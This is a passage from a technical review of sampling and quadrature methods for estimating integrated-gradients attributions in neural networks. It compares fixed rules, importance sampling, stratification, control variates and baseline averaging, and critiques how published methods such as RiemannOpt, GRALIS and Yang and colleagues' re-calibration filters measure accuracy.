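| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Big | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points, so the true averages are at least this high. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoid rule, which needed 17% to 39% fewer points than the left sum in this table. For every network, though, it was less accurate than the left and right sums on some images. They did not test the midpoint rule, but its typical error on a jump at a random position equals the trapezoid rule's, so it would probably need a similar number of points.

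Exact integration is practical only for smaller networks. It takes one gradient per piece, or 14,065 for the big network, while the trapezoid rule gets within 5% with 223. On large ImageNet networks, finding the pieces alone took over an hour because of very large max-pooling layers. ExactLine also requires a piecewise-linear network, which rules out transformers. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running it on a test set before deployment to learn how many ordinary points the model needs.

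### When jumps far outnumber the points

The $1/m$ rate for jumps assumes that most cells contain no jump and the rest contain one. In the CIFAR10 tests, the trapezoid rule reached 5% error with 28 to 63 pieces per point. The rates would apply only with thousands of gradients, which would be enough to integrate exactly.

When each cell contains many small jumps that together follow a smooth curve, $h$ behaves like a smooth function at the scale of a cell, and the midpoint rule does well. If the jumps go up and down at random, the value at one point is a poor estimate of the values in the rest of its cell, and the error falls roughly like $1/\sqrt m$ wherever in the cell the point lies. A real path gradient probably has both a smooth trend and random jitter around it. Even spacing removes most of the error from the trend but not the error from the jitter.

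Graphics researchers have seen this transition. In simulations with 256 points and up to about 100 jumps, Ramamoorthi and colleagues found that stratified sampling had about twice the variance of evenly spaced points. The two methods became about equally accurate when visibility was so complex that single cells held several jumps. *Consequences Of Stratified Sampling In Graphics* (Mitchell, 1996) found that the variance of a stratified pixel average fell like $m^{-2}$ in the best case. In the worst case it fell like $m^{-1}$, the same rate as with independent points.

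### RiemannOpt: moving the fixed points

Fixed points don't have to be evenly spaced. RiemannOpt, the method of Swain and Singhi, chooses their positions to minimise a bound on the error of the left sum. A first-order Taylor expansion in each cell gives

$$\Bigl|\,\text{left sum} - \int_0^1 h_i\,d\alpha\,\Bigr| \;\lesssim\; \frac12\sum_k \bigl|h_i'(\alpha_k)\bigr|\,(\alpha_{k+1}-\alpha_k)^2 .$$

The method has three steps:

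1. Compute gradients at 128 evenly spaced positions for 200 correctly classified ImageNet images. Estimate $|h_i'|$ from the differences between neighbouring gradients, and average it over all features and images.
2. Find the $m$ positions that minimise the bound, using Powell's method, a numerical optimiser that needs no derivatives.
3. Use these positions for every other image, weighting each gradient by the width of its cell.

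The sum still estimates ordinary IG because the last step includes the cell widths. For Inception-v3, the gradient changed fastest around $\alpha = 0.1$, where the image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. Swain and Singhi plotted the profile for several individual images and found roughly the same shape, so they used one set of positions for all images.

They measured the completeness gap as a share of the output change, on about 40,000 images:

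| Points | IG, evenly spaced | IG, RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

The gap shrinks by 43% at 16 points, but there is no gain at 128. The paper's claimed reduction in gradients of up to fourfold comes from Blur IG, which follows a different path, from a blurred image to a sharp one. For ordinary IG, 16 optimised points were slightly less accurate than 32 evenly spaced ones, so the reduction was less than twofold. The small gain at higher counts fits Walker and colleagues' finding that adaptive spacing had only a minor effect on ordinary IG.

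The bound may explain part of this. It adds up absolute values, but the errors of an evenly spaced left sum largely cancel when $h$ rises and then falls back, and uneven spacing disturbs that cancellation. Swain and Singhi compare their positions only with evenly spaced ones, so their table doesn't show whether the midpoint or trapezoid rule would have done as well without a pilot.

They acknowledge that the completeness gap is only a lower limit on the total error, and the same caution applies to the convergence rate in the table. From 16 to 128 evenly spaced points, the gap fell almost elevenfold, slightly more than the factor of 8 that $1/m$ would give and much more than the factor of 2.8 that $1/\sqrt m$ would give. This suggests that the summed path gradient has a strong trend that even spacing can exploit. Single pixels may have more jitter and converge more slowly.

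### Where the gradient changes, or where it is large

The bound also yields a formula for the best spacing. If the user places $m$ points with density $\rho(\alpha)$, the cell at $\alpha$ has a width of about $1/(m\rho(\alpha))$, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{2m}\int_0^1 \frac{|h'(\alpha)|}{\rho(\alpha)}\,d\alpha .$$

This has the same form as the variance integral for importance sampling, with $|h'|$ in place of $h^2$. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument therefore gives

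$$\rho(\alpha) \propto \sqrt{|h'(\alpha)|}, \qquad\text{where the best density for independent draws is}\quad q(\alpha) \propto |h(\alpha)| .$$

Fixed points work best where the gradient changes, rather than where it is large, as with independent random points. If $h$ is large and constant over a long stretch, one fixed point with the right weight gives the exact integral there. Independent sampling needs many points in that stretch because the number that land in it varies from run to run, and each has a large value.

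Stratified points behave more like fixed ones. Drawing one uniform point in each cell and weighting it by the cell's width $w$ gives a variance of about $\sum h'^2 w^4/12$ for smooth $h$. Minimising this variance also gives a density proportional to $\sqrt{|h'|}$, because the number of points in each stretch no longer varies.

### Eight gradients on the two-feature example

In the two-feature example, $h$ is $(9, 1)$ on the first tenth of the path and $(0.5, -0.5)$ on the rest, so IG is $(1.35, -0.35)$, which has length 1.395. The errors below are calculated lengths of the error vector when each method uses eight gradients. For the random methods, they are root-mean-square lengths.

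| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Independent uniform points | 0.92 |
| Stratified uniform points | 0.43 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.43 |
| Trapezoid | 0.25 |
| Independent points, optimal density | 0.23 |
| Midpoint | 0.22 |
| Stratified points, optimal density | 0.077 |

To stratify with a density, the user divides the interval from 0 to 1 into eight equal parts, draws a random number $u$ in each, and takes the position below which $q$ has total probability $u$. The weights are still $1/q$. Here the optimal density puts 4.7 of the eight draws in the first tenth on average. The number varies widely when the draws are independent, but stratifying makes it always 4 or 5, which cuts the error to a third.

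The fixed rules' errors depend on where their points happen to fall relative to the jump. For any rule whose weights add up to 1, the error in this example is 8.63 times the difference between 0.1 and the total weight of the points in the first tenth. The midpoint rule has one of its eight points there, with a weight of 0.125, so its error is $8.63 \times 0.025 = 0.22$. With ten points it is exact, but with 14 its error is 0.25. Gauss–Legendre does badly because its second point is at 0.1017, just past the jump. Sotoudeh and Thakur found the same problem in real networks, where five points could be very accurate while four or six were poor, so they required the error to stay low.

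The optimal density is unknown in practice, so the error in the last row of the table can't be achieved by design. A realistic substitute is the density built from output changes over ten cells, with a 50% uniform share. Stratified draws from it have an error of 0.082, only slightly higher than that in the last row. But measuring the output changes takes nine forward passes beyond the two at the ends of the path, which use as much compute as three to four and a half gradients. With that extra compute, the midpoint rule could use 11 or 12 points, which would reduce its error to 0.078 or 0.144. On this path, importance sampling has no clear advantage over the midpoint rule, the simplest good fixed rule, when both use the same compute.

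The density also works with fixed points. Taking the centre of each of the eight parts instead of a random $u$ gives an error of 0.050. Most of the improvement in the table comes from placing the points according to the density and spreading them out, and randomness adds nothing to the accuracy here.

An adaptive rule could do even better on a single jump. It computes the gradient at both ends of the path, then repeatedly halves the interval in which the gradient changes. Eight gradients locate the jump to within $1/64$ of the path. With thousands of jumps, this search has the same problem as ExactLine.

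### The known output change as a control variate

Two forward passes give the exact output change $F(x) - F(x')$, which is the integral of the summed path gradient $s = \sum_i h_i$. Because its integral is known, $s$ can serve as a control variate for correcting the individual attributions. The corrected estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i - \beta_i\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^n \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_j - \bigl[F(x)-F(x')\bigr]\Bigr).$$

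The bracket is the signed completeness gap, and $\beta_i$ is the share of it assigned to feature $i$. With uniform draws, the best choice is $\beta_i = \mathrm{Cov}(h_i, s)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$. This multiplies the variance by $1-r_i^2$, where $r_i$ is the correlation between $h_i$ and $s$ along the path.

In the two-feature example this looks perfect. The sum $s$ is 10 in the first tenth and 0 afterwards, and

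$$h_1 = 0.5 + 0.85\,s, \qquad h_2 = -0.5 + 0.15\,s$$

everywhere on the path. With $\beta = (0.85, 0.15)$, every run returns exactly $(1.35, -0.35)$. The reason is that $h$ takes only two values, and a straight line always fits two points. Even then the user has to learn $\beta$ from draws in both stretches, and eight independent uniform draws miss the first tenth 43% of the time.

The fit is no longer perfect when the gradient takes a third value. Suppose the plateau's gradient is $(0.5, -0.5)$ on its first half and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ on its second. The components sum to zero on both halves, so the sum can't distinguish them. With the best $\beta$ and eight uniform draws, the error is 0.24, compared with 0.99 without the correction and 0.44 with the optimal density alone. The control variate does better here because it removes the variation between the steep stretch and the plateau without taking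 draws away from the plateau. As a rule of thumb, *Monte Carlo Integration* suggests using a known function that resembles the integrand as a control variate if the difference between the two is nearly constant, and as a sampling density if their ratio is nearly constant.

The gain is likely to be smaller on an image, because the sum runs over about 150,000 pixel values and many individual pixels may correlate only weakly with that sum. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce a pixel's variance by 9%.

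The correction also makes the completeness check uninformative. The best coefficients always add up to 1, because $\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(h_i, s) = \mathrm{Var}(s)$. The corrected attributions therefore add up to the output change in every run, however wrong they are individually. A user should record the completeness gap before applying the correction.

### What randomness still buys

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so repeating it reveals nothing about its error. An unbiased random estimate has no systematic error, so the scatter between independent runs shows how far a typical run is from the truth. *Monte Carlo Integration* calls this the main reason for preferring unbiased estimators. The scatter can still understate the error if every run misses the same narrow spike.

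Stratified sampling with one draw per cell gives no scatter within a cell. The user can instead take two draws, $a_j$ and $b_j$, in each of $m/2$ cells of width $w = 2/m$. For each feature, an unbiased estimate of the variance is then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m/2} \frac{w^2\,(a_j - b_j)^2}{4}.$$

The wider cells double the typical error when $h$ is smooth and raise it by about 41% for a single jump at a random position. In the two-feature example with eight gradients, the error rises from 0.43 to 0.75.

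Unbiasedness matters more when the user averages attributions over many inputs or baselines. Averaging over 100 paths shrinks independent random errors tenfold. It also shrinks a fixed rule's errors if they vary in sign, but it doesn't remove any part that is the same on every path. The left sum has such an error if the gradient tends to be larger at the baseline than at the input.

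## How should a budget be split between baselines and path points?

With one fixed baseline, the whole gradient budget goes to one path. Some attribution methods average IG over many baselines, so the user has to decide how many baselines to use and how many gradients to compute on each path.

The main reason to average over several baselines is that any single baseline hides part of the input. Erion, Janizek and colleagues point out that a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero (*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, 2019). If a classifier recognised a black cat by its fur, the explanation would leave out the fur. Averaging also makes it less likely that one baseline dominates the result, according to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021).

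Erion and colleagues call their averaged method expected gradients. Write $h(x', \alpha)$ for the path gradient at position $\alpha$ on the path from baseline $x'$. Then

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim \text{uniform}}\bigl[h_i(x', \alpha)\bigr],$$

where $D$ is a distribution of baselines, usually the training data. The attributions add up to the output on the input minus the average output over the baselines. This is a different target from IG with any single baseline, and it depends on $D$. If $D$ is the input plus a little random noise, for example, the attributions explain only how the input differs from its near neighbours.

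Erion and colleagues compared the two targets on 18 benchmark scores that use synthetic data to test whether an attribution method finds the features a model relies on. Expected gradients scored higher than IG on 17 of them, by at most about 7%. The reported p-value of 0.00007 assumes the 18 scores are independent, which is doubtful because they all come from the same synthetic benchmark.

### One random baseline for each gradient

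Running IG separately for every baseline would take 2.5 million gradients per explanation if the baselines were the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and each path had 50 points. Erion and colleagues instead draw a random baseline and a random position on its path together, compute one gradient there, and average over many such draws. They used 100 draws for the attribution maps they show.

Random sampling suits the integral over baselines and $\alpha$ better than it suits the integral along a single path. With $m$ points in $d$ dimensions, a midpoint grid has only $m^{1/d}$ points along each axis, and its error for a smooth integrand falls like $m^{-2/d}$. The error of random sampling falls like $m^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, so the grid converges much faster on a single path, where $d = 1$, at the same rate when $d = 4$, and more slowly in higher dimensions. For a colour image of 224 by 224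 pixels, the integral has 150,529 dimensions, one for each value in the baseline and one for $\alpha$, so a grid with just two points per axis would need $2^{150{,}529}$ gradients.

### Why one point per path is usually best

Suppose the user draws $R$ baselines and $k$ independent positions on each path, for a total of $m = Rk$ gradients. Two things make the estimate vary. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the exact IG value from one baseline to another, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of $h$ along a path, averaged over baselines. The average of $k$ points on one path has variance $V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/k$, and averaging over $R$ independent paths divides this by $R$:

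$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{R} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{Rk} = \frac{k\,V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}{m}.$$

For a fixed budget, this is smallest at $k = 1$. A second point on the same path gives no new information about the other baselines, and loading another training image takes almost no time.

Take 50 gradients, the budget Yang and colleagues used in their experiments, with $V_{\text{between}} = 4$ and $V_{\text{within}} = 6$:

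| Points per path | Baselines | Variance, independent points | Variance if each path were integrated exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 1 | 4.12 | 4.00 |

Going from one point per path to five raises the typical error from 0.45 to 0.72. The last row is ordinary IG with one randomly chosen baseline. Its 50 points integrate that path well, so nearly all the error comes from having only one baseline.

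### When more points per path are better

The last column of the table shows the first exception. If a fixed rule with $k$ points integrates each path almost exactly, only the variance between baselines remains, and the total is $kV_{\text{between}}/m$. This is lower than the variance with one random point per path when

$$V_{\text{within}} > (k-1)\,V_{\text{between}}.$$

In the example, a rule that was accurate with two points would do better (0.16 against 0.20), but one that needed three would do worse (0.24). Few networks have path gradients smooth enough for two points to be enough.

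A second exception is a baseline that is expensive to produce, for instance because a generative model has to fill in part of the image. If one baseline costs as much as $c$ gradients, the best number of points per path is about

$$k^* = \sqrt{c\,\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}},$$

a standard result from survey sampling that Bettencourt and colleagues apply to gradients from diffusion models. With $c = 6$ and the variances above, $k^* = 3$, which gives 23% less variance than $k = 1$ for the same total cost.

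The third exception is a small fixed set of baselines. If the target is the average over five particular images, the user can give each of them ten points. Variation between baselines then adds no error, and even with independent points the estimate has a variance of only $6/50 = 0.12$. Drawing the baselines at random from the same five images would bring it back to 0.20. If $h$ varies more along some paths than others, each path should get points in proportion to the standard deviation of $h$ along it.

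When the set of baselines is larger but still limited, using each baseline at most once reduces the variance. Picking 50 different baselines out of 100 roughly halves the between-baseline part of the variance and lowers the total from 0.20 to 0.16.

### Random outer draws with a fixed rule inside

Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, proves an error bound for a method that combines randomly drawn feature orderings with a midpoint rule, using one fixed baseline. For each feature, the path moves that feature and all earlier ones in the ordering from their baseline values to their input values, while the rest stay at the baseline. The method averages over orderings, giving more weight to points near the baseline.

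With $r$ orderings and $k$ midpoints per path, the error in a feature's weighted average, before a final normalisation, is at most

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{r\delta}} + \frac{C}{k^2}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $A$ is the largest size a single draw can have, and $C$ depends on the network's third derivatives. More orderings shrink only the first term, and more midpoints shrink only the second. If the cost is proportional to $rk$, minimising the sum makes $k$ grow like the fifth root of the budget. A user with 32 times the compute should therefore take 16 times as many orderings but only twice as many points per path.

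The bound is too loose to guarantee the accuracy of a typical run. Fanale's experiment on breast tissue images used 30 orderings and 10 midpoints. At 95% confidence, the first term alone is $0.82A$, and reducing it to $0.05A$ would require 8,000 orderings. The proof also assumes three continuous derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't have. The experiment used a DenseNet, which is normally built with ReLUs.

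GRALIS also estimates a different quantity from IG. Even with exact integration and uniform weights, it attributes only half the value of a product of two features. On the tissue images, the sum of its attributions differed from the output change by about 0.40 on average, and using more gradients can remove only the part of that gap caused by sampling.

The experiment paired orderings with their reverses, a technique called antithetic sampling. Each reversed ordering needs its own gradients, so a fair comparison uses twice as many independent orderings as pairs. Pairing does better only if the two results in a pair tend to have errors in opposite directions, which Fanale expects but doesn't prove.

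On an IG path, the equivalent is to pair $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$. For $h(\alpha) = 3\alpha^2$, the average of such a pair has a variance of 0.05, compared with 0.40 for two independent points. But if $h$ is symmetric about the middle of the path, both points give the same value, and the variance is twice that of two independent points. With expected gradients, each pair uses two gradients on one baseline, so in the 50-gradient example the variance can't fall below 0.16.

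### Spreading positions across different baselines

A user with 50 gradients can spread out the positions without reusing any baseline by cutting the path into 50 cells and giving each of 50 random baselines a random position in a different cell. This removes most of the variance caused by a trend that all the paths share, such as larger gradients near the baseline. If that trend accounts for 3 of the variance of 10 per draw, the variance of the estimate falls from 0.20 to about 0.14. This is lower than the variance with two points per path, even if those two points integrated each path exactly.

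The best recent measurements of this kind of stratification come from Bettencourt and colleagues' work on diffusion models. They integrate over noise levels instead of path positions, and they take gradients with respect to the parameters of a 3D object or a model. But their sampling problem also has two levels. In their text-to-3D task, each outer draw is a rendered image of the object, and each inner draw adds noise to that image at a random level.

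They measured how much compute the simplest estimator, with one uniform noise level per render, would need to match the variance of each alternative:

| Noise levels per render | Uniform | Importance sampling | Stratified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.93 | 1.66 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 3.01 | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| 32 | 1.98 | 2.09 | 2.08 | 2.18 |

Most of the gain comes from reusing renders, which take a lot of compute. When Bettencourt and colleagues set the compute for rendering to zero in a simulation, one noise level per render was best for every method, which agrees with the formula for stored baselines. At eight noise levels per render, importance sampling and stratification saved about the same amount, and together they gave 25% more than reuse alone.

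Their second task was training-data attribution, which ranks training examples by their influence on a model's output. Each example is fixed, like the single baseline in ordinary IG, so there is no variance from an outer draw. They used each of 11 videos in turn as the query, ranked the other ten, and compared the rankings with those from the full budget of 768 noise levels. Stratification raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.81 with 64 noise levels, equivalent to using 3.8 times the compute, and from 0.81 to 0.92 with 256, equivalent to 2.9 times.

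Bettencourt and colleagues sampled the noise levels uniformly because the length of the gradient was nearly the same at most of them, so those savings did not come from importance sampling.

In the text-to-3D task, where each render used one noise level, spreading the levels across renders gave no gain. Spreading may also fail to help expected gradients if the paths have little trend in common.

### Importance sampling over baselines and positions

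Importance sampling can cover both choices at once. The user draws the pair $(x', \alpha)$ from a joint density $q$ and multiplies each gradient by $p(x')/q(x', \alpha)$, where $p$ is the density of the baseline distribution $D$. The derivation for a single path carries over, so the lowest total variance comes from

$$q^*(x', \alpha) \propto p(x')\,\|h(x', \alpha)\|.$$

Suppose one baseline in ten gives a feature an attribution of 11 and the others give it 1, with $h$ constant along each path. The average is 2 and the variance per draw is 9. If the user draws the rare baselines 55% of the time, their weight is $0.1/0.55$ and every weighted draw equals 2.

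The distance from the baseline to the input takes little compute and gives a rough guess of which baselines have large path gradients, since every entry of $h$ contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$. The guess can be wrong because the partial derivatives may be small on a long path, so the user should also draw some baselines from $D$ itself.

A simpler option is to draw baselines from $D$ as usual and use one density over positions for all of them. The best such density is proportional to the square root of the average of $\|h(x', \alpha)\|^2$ over baselines, as with one density for many images. It is higher at positions where the average gradient is large or where gradients vary widely between baselines. The choice of density can reduce only the within-path variance, so the total variance in the 50-gradient example can't fall below 0.08.

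Choosing a representative set of baselines reduces the error that comes from sampling them. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm called kernel thinning to pick about $\sqrt{n}$ examples out of $n$, for instance 100 out of 10,000. The algorithm chooses them so that the averages of smooth functions over the subset stay close to those over the full data. In tests with four explanation methods and more than 50 datasets, kernel thinning often matched the accuracy of random selection while using a half to a third as many samples.

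Choosing the subset needs no gradients, and the same subset can be used for every input. However, the estimate then converges to the average over the subset, which differs slightly from the original target. Also, the supporting theorem for explanations of single inputs bounds errors in averages of the model's outputs, while expected gradients averages the model's gradients.

### Attributions as a training penalty

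Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients partly to control, during training, what a network relies on. They add a penalty on the attributions to the usual loss, for example to encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions. In earlier work they cite, computing full IG at every training step made training up to 30 times longer. They found that a single draw per input is enough, which adds one gradient call per step. The baselines can be other inputs from the same batch, which avoids loading extra data.

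A single draw is very noisy, but if the draws are unbiased, their errors tend to cancel over thousands of training steps. A fixed position, such as the midpoint of every path, would repeat the same error at every step, and the network could learn to keep its gradients small at the midpoint while leaving them large elsewhere.

This argument is exact only if the penalty is linear in the attributions, and the penalties Erion and colleagues used are not. They involve absolute differences, squares and a measure of inequality called the Gini coefficient. For a squared penalty on an unbiased estimate $\hat\phi$ of an attribution $\phi$,

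$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\phi^2\bigr] = \phi^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi).$$

If the true attribution is 1 and a single draw has a variance of 10, the average squared penalty is 11 instead of 1, so training mostly reduces the variance. Multiplying two independent draws removes this bias, because the expected product is $\phi^2$, but it takes twice as many gradients. Penalties on the absolute value of the attribution have no equally simple fix.

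The network trained with the noisy penalty was still more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 images with heavy added noise, although its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. Some of that robustness may come from the variance term, which discourages large and uneven gradients.

More draws per step may not train a better network. In a third task, Bettencourt and colleagues trained a model to generate images in a single step. Using 16 stratified noise levels per generated image, rather than one, cut the variance of the training gradient about 32-fold but made each step take 1.55 times as long. The images were no better for the same total training time.

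## Do published sampling methods still estimate the original integral?

Some published methods still estimate the original integral. The unevenly spaced fixed rules of Bhat and Raychowdhury and of Swain and Singhi weight each gradient by the width of its cell, so their estimates approach ordinary IG as the number of gradients grows. Other methods discard some gradients, or sample one part of the path more heavily without correcting for it, so their estimates approach a different quantity. A user may have good reasons to prefer that quantity, but a better benchmark score for such a method is little evidence of how accurately it integrates.

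### How re-calibration uses importance sampling

Yang and colleagues appeal to importance sampling most directly in their re-calibration method. They start from the problem that attributions often change sign from one pixel to the next, even within a uniform region of the image. Many methods hide this by taking absolute values before drawing the map, which changes the ranking of the pixels and discards the signed scores for which completeness holds.

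Yang and colleagues blame the baselines. A baseline should represent the absence of a feature, and they look for absence in the direction that lowers the score of the class. Different features may need different baselines, so the resulting path is no longer a straight line. Rather than compute these baselines from scratch, they take the ones that an existing method supplies and filter them, in one of two ways:

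- **Valid interpolations.** For feature $i$, keep the partial derivative at a path point only if it has the same sign as the difference between the input's value and the point's value.
- **Valid references.** Average the gradients along the whole path from one baseline, and keep that baseline for feature $i$ only if the attribution it gives is positive.

The importance-sampling argument supports the second filter. Yang and colleagues begin with the standard estimator, the average of $h/q$ over draws from $q$, where $h$ is the path gradient of one feature and $q$ is the importance function. They call the ratio $\beta = h/q$. In Lemma 2, they state that if $h/\beta$ fluctuates only slightly, the average of $\beta$ approximates the integral. Their proof is that a density that fluctuates slightly is approximately uniform, so uniformly sampled inputs can replace draws from $q$.

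Because the fluctuations may be large over a full path, the idea is applied to separate segments. A segment is then treated as a baseline instead, one whose estimated attribution is positive, and the final attribution is the average over those baselines.

### The lemma describes uniform sampling

The ratio of $h$ to $\beta$ is $q$. Lemma 2 therefore assumes that the importance function is nearly constant, whereas low variance requires $h/q$ to be nearly constant. Both conditions can hold only if $h$ itself hardly varies, in which case a few evenly spaced points are enough to estimate the integral.

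If $q$ is exactly uniform, $\beta$ equals $h$ and the lemma reduces to plain Monte Carlo. If $q$ isn't uniform, averaging $\beta$ over uniform draws gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{h(\alpha)}{q(\alpha)}\,d\alpha \quad\text{instead of}\quad \int_0^1 h(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

For $F(x) = x^2$ with baseline 0 and input 1, the path gradient is $2\alpha$ and IG is 1. With $q(\alpha) = 0.5 + \alpha$, the first integral is $2 - \ln 3 \approx 0.90$, so the estimate converges to a value about 10% too low. If $q$ is within a small $\varepsilon$ of 1 everywhere, the error is also small, at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\int|h|$. But such a density puts its points almost where uniform sampling would, so it can't save many gradient evaluations.

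Importance sampling can use a density that is constant within each segment of the path and differs between segments, as long as every segment gets some draws and each draw gets its importance weight. Splitting the path this way could have supported the argument, but the published algorithm has no density and no importance weights. The re-calibrated version of a method can use the same gradients as the original and differs only in which results it discards, so any improvement comes from the filter, not from better-placed points.

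### Keeping only the positive results

Suppose three baselines give two features the following attributions. Each baseline's attributions add up to an output change of 2.

| | Baseline 1 | Baseline 2 | Baseline 3 | Mean | Mean of positive values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The ordinary average over baselines preserves the sum. The filtered average raises it to 4.5, because the filter removes baseline 3 for feature 1 and baseline 1 for feature 2. The two features are then averaged over different sets of baselines, so there is no single output change that their attributions should sum to.

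Adding baselines doesn't remove this error. If $A_i$ is feature $i$'s estimated attribution from a randomly drawn baseline, the filtered average converges to the conditional mean

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i \mid A_i > 0],$$

which is larger than $\mathbb{E}[A_i]$ whenever $A_i$ is sometimes negative. In the language of importance sampling, the filter gives zero density to part of the integrand, and no weight can restore what the user never counts.

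The conditional mean can also reverse the ranking of two features. A feature with attributions of 1, 1 and 1 has a mean of 1, and one with 5, −4 and −4 has a mean of −1. After the filter removes the −4s, the means are 1 and 5. Yang and colleagues object to absolute values partly because they reorder the pixels, which the filter can also do.

A less obvious problem is that the filter turns noise into positive attribution. Suppose a feature's average attribution is zero and its estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The mean of the positive estimates is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s \approx 0.8s$. With the variances from the earlier 50-gradient example, 4 between baselines and 6 within paths, the filtered attribution is 2.5 with one random point per path, 1.8 with five independent points per path, and 1.6 with exact integration along every path. As the number of baselines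 grows, the noise in an ordinary average shrinks towards zero, but the filtered average approaches a value that depends on how accurately the user estimates each path. A noisy, irrelevant pixel can therefore rank above a relevant one with less noise.

### The scaling factor

Both algorithms multiply their average by a constant $\lambda$. Lemma 1 sets $\lambda$ to 2, on the grounds that points spread evenly between the baseline and the input are, on average, half as far from the input as the baseline is.

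This belongs to the first filter, which multiplies each gradient by the distance from the input to that particular path point. At position $\alpha$ the remaining distance is $1-\alpha$ of the whole. Without the sign test, the method would therefore estimate

$$\int_0^1 2(1-\alpha)\,h_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

This equals IG if $h_i$ is constant, but in general the average of a product isn't the product of the averages. In the one-variable example where $h$ is 2 up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, it gives 1.5 instead of 1. The factor $\lambda = 2$ is also exact only for infinitely many points. With five points placed as in the proof of Lemma 1, the average distance is 0.6 of the full distance, so $\lambda = 2$ overstates the attribution by 20% even when the gradient is constant.

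The second filter multiplies the average gradient by the full distance from baseline to input, so its correct factor $\lambda$ is 1. Using 2 would double every attribution and raise the sum in the three-baseline example from 4.5 to 9. This matters to anyone who reads the attributions as shares of the output, but it doesn't change the ranking of features because $\lambda$ is the same for all of them.

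### The case for the filter

The filter makes more sense as a definition of a new kind of attribution than as an estimator. Suppose a good baseline for a feature is one where the feature's contribution to the class is absent. Moving from that baseline to the input should then add evidence for the class and give a positive attribution. A negative attribution suggests that the baseline contains more evidence for the class at that pixel than the input does, so it represents absence poorly. On this view, the user should discard that baseline for that pixel, and the discarded baselines may well differ between pixels.

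The argument is weaker for features that really count against the class. If a pixel lowers the score relative to every sensible baseline, its attribution should be negative, but the filter can't return a negative value. The filter is therefore more useful for finding the object in the picture than for explaining why the score wasn't higher.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their discussion of limitations, where they write that the modification "carries the risk of violating the completeness axiom". The three-baseline example shows that the modification does violate the axiom whenever some attributions are negative.

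Selecting the same baselines for every feature preserves the sum. Anh (2025) introduced weighted average gradients, which scores how suitable each baseline is for a given input and can drop the unsuitable ones. Anh reports improvements of 10% to 35% over expected gradients on the main metrics. If the baselines' weights add up to 1, the attributions still add up to the model's output for the input minus the weighted average of its outputs for the baselines. In the example, dropping baseline 3 for both features gives attributions of 2 and 0, which sum to the correct 2. The target still differs from the plain average over baselines, but it has a clear meaning.

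### What the re-calibration experiments measured

Yang and colleagues applied their filters to five methods, each with 50 backward passes per ImageNet image:

| Method | Baselines | Baselines × points per path |
|---|---|---|
| IG-Uniform | Uniform noise | 10 × 5 |
| IG-SG | Input plus Gaussian noise | 10 × 5 |
| IG-SQ | As IG-SG, but with squared gradients | 10 × 5 |
| Expected gradients | Training images | 50 × 1 |
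| AGI | Adversarially altered copies of the input | 5 × 10 |

On the smaller images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every method used 30 passes.

The main test was DiffID, which four of the five authors had introduced in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*. It compares the model's output when an image keeps only its highest-ranked pixels with its output when the image keeps only its lowest-ranked ones. Taking the difference is meant to reduce the effect of showing the network unnatural, partly erased images. On ImageNet with ResNet-34 and VGG-16, re-calibration raised the DiffID scores of all five methods, with the largest gains for IG-Uniform, IG-SG and AGI. DiffROAR makes a similar comparison but first retrains the network on the altered images. Re-calibration generally improved DiffROAR scores too, on both CIFAR datasets.

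Both tests depend only on the order of the attributions, not their size. A third test, Sensitivity-n, comes closer to a numerical check. It removes random sets of pixels and correlates the sum of their attributions with the change in the output. Yang and colleagues used 100 random sets of each size and averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, and re-calibrated attributions generally had higher correlations. But doubling every sum or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the correlation, so the test can't detect a wrong $\lambda$ or the inflated total.

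Yang and colleagues also compared the two filters, using IG-Uniform with five points per path and different numbers of baselines. On ResNet-34, the valid-reference filter scored well with only a few baselines, while the point-by-point filter needed many. On VGG-16, the valid-reference filter did not beat the point-by-point filter. They attribute the difference to VGG-16's more complicated decision pathway, along which a linear path gives a poor estimate of the integral, and say that shortcut connections flatten the pathway in ResNet-34.

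That may be right, but the comparison can't show it. The two filters converge to different quantities, so one could rank pixels better on one network and worse on another even if neither had any numerical error. Showing that a filter integrates efficiently would require measuring how far each estimate is from its own converged value. The paper's experiments didn't measure error against any converged integral, whether of ordinary IG, the base methods or the filtered versions.

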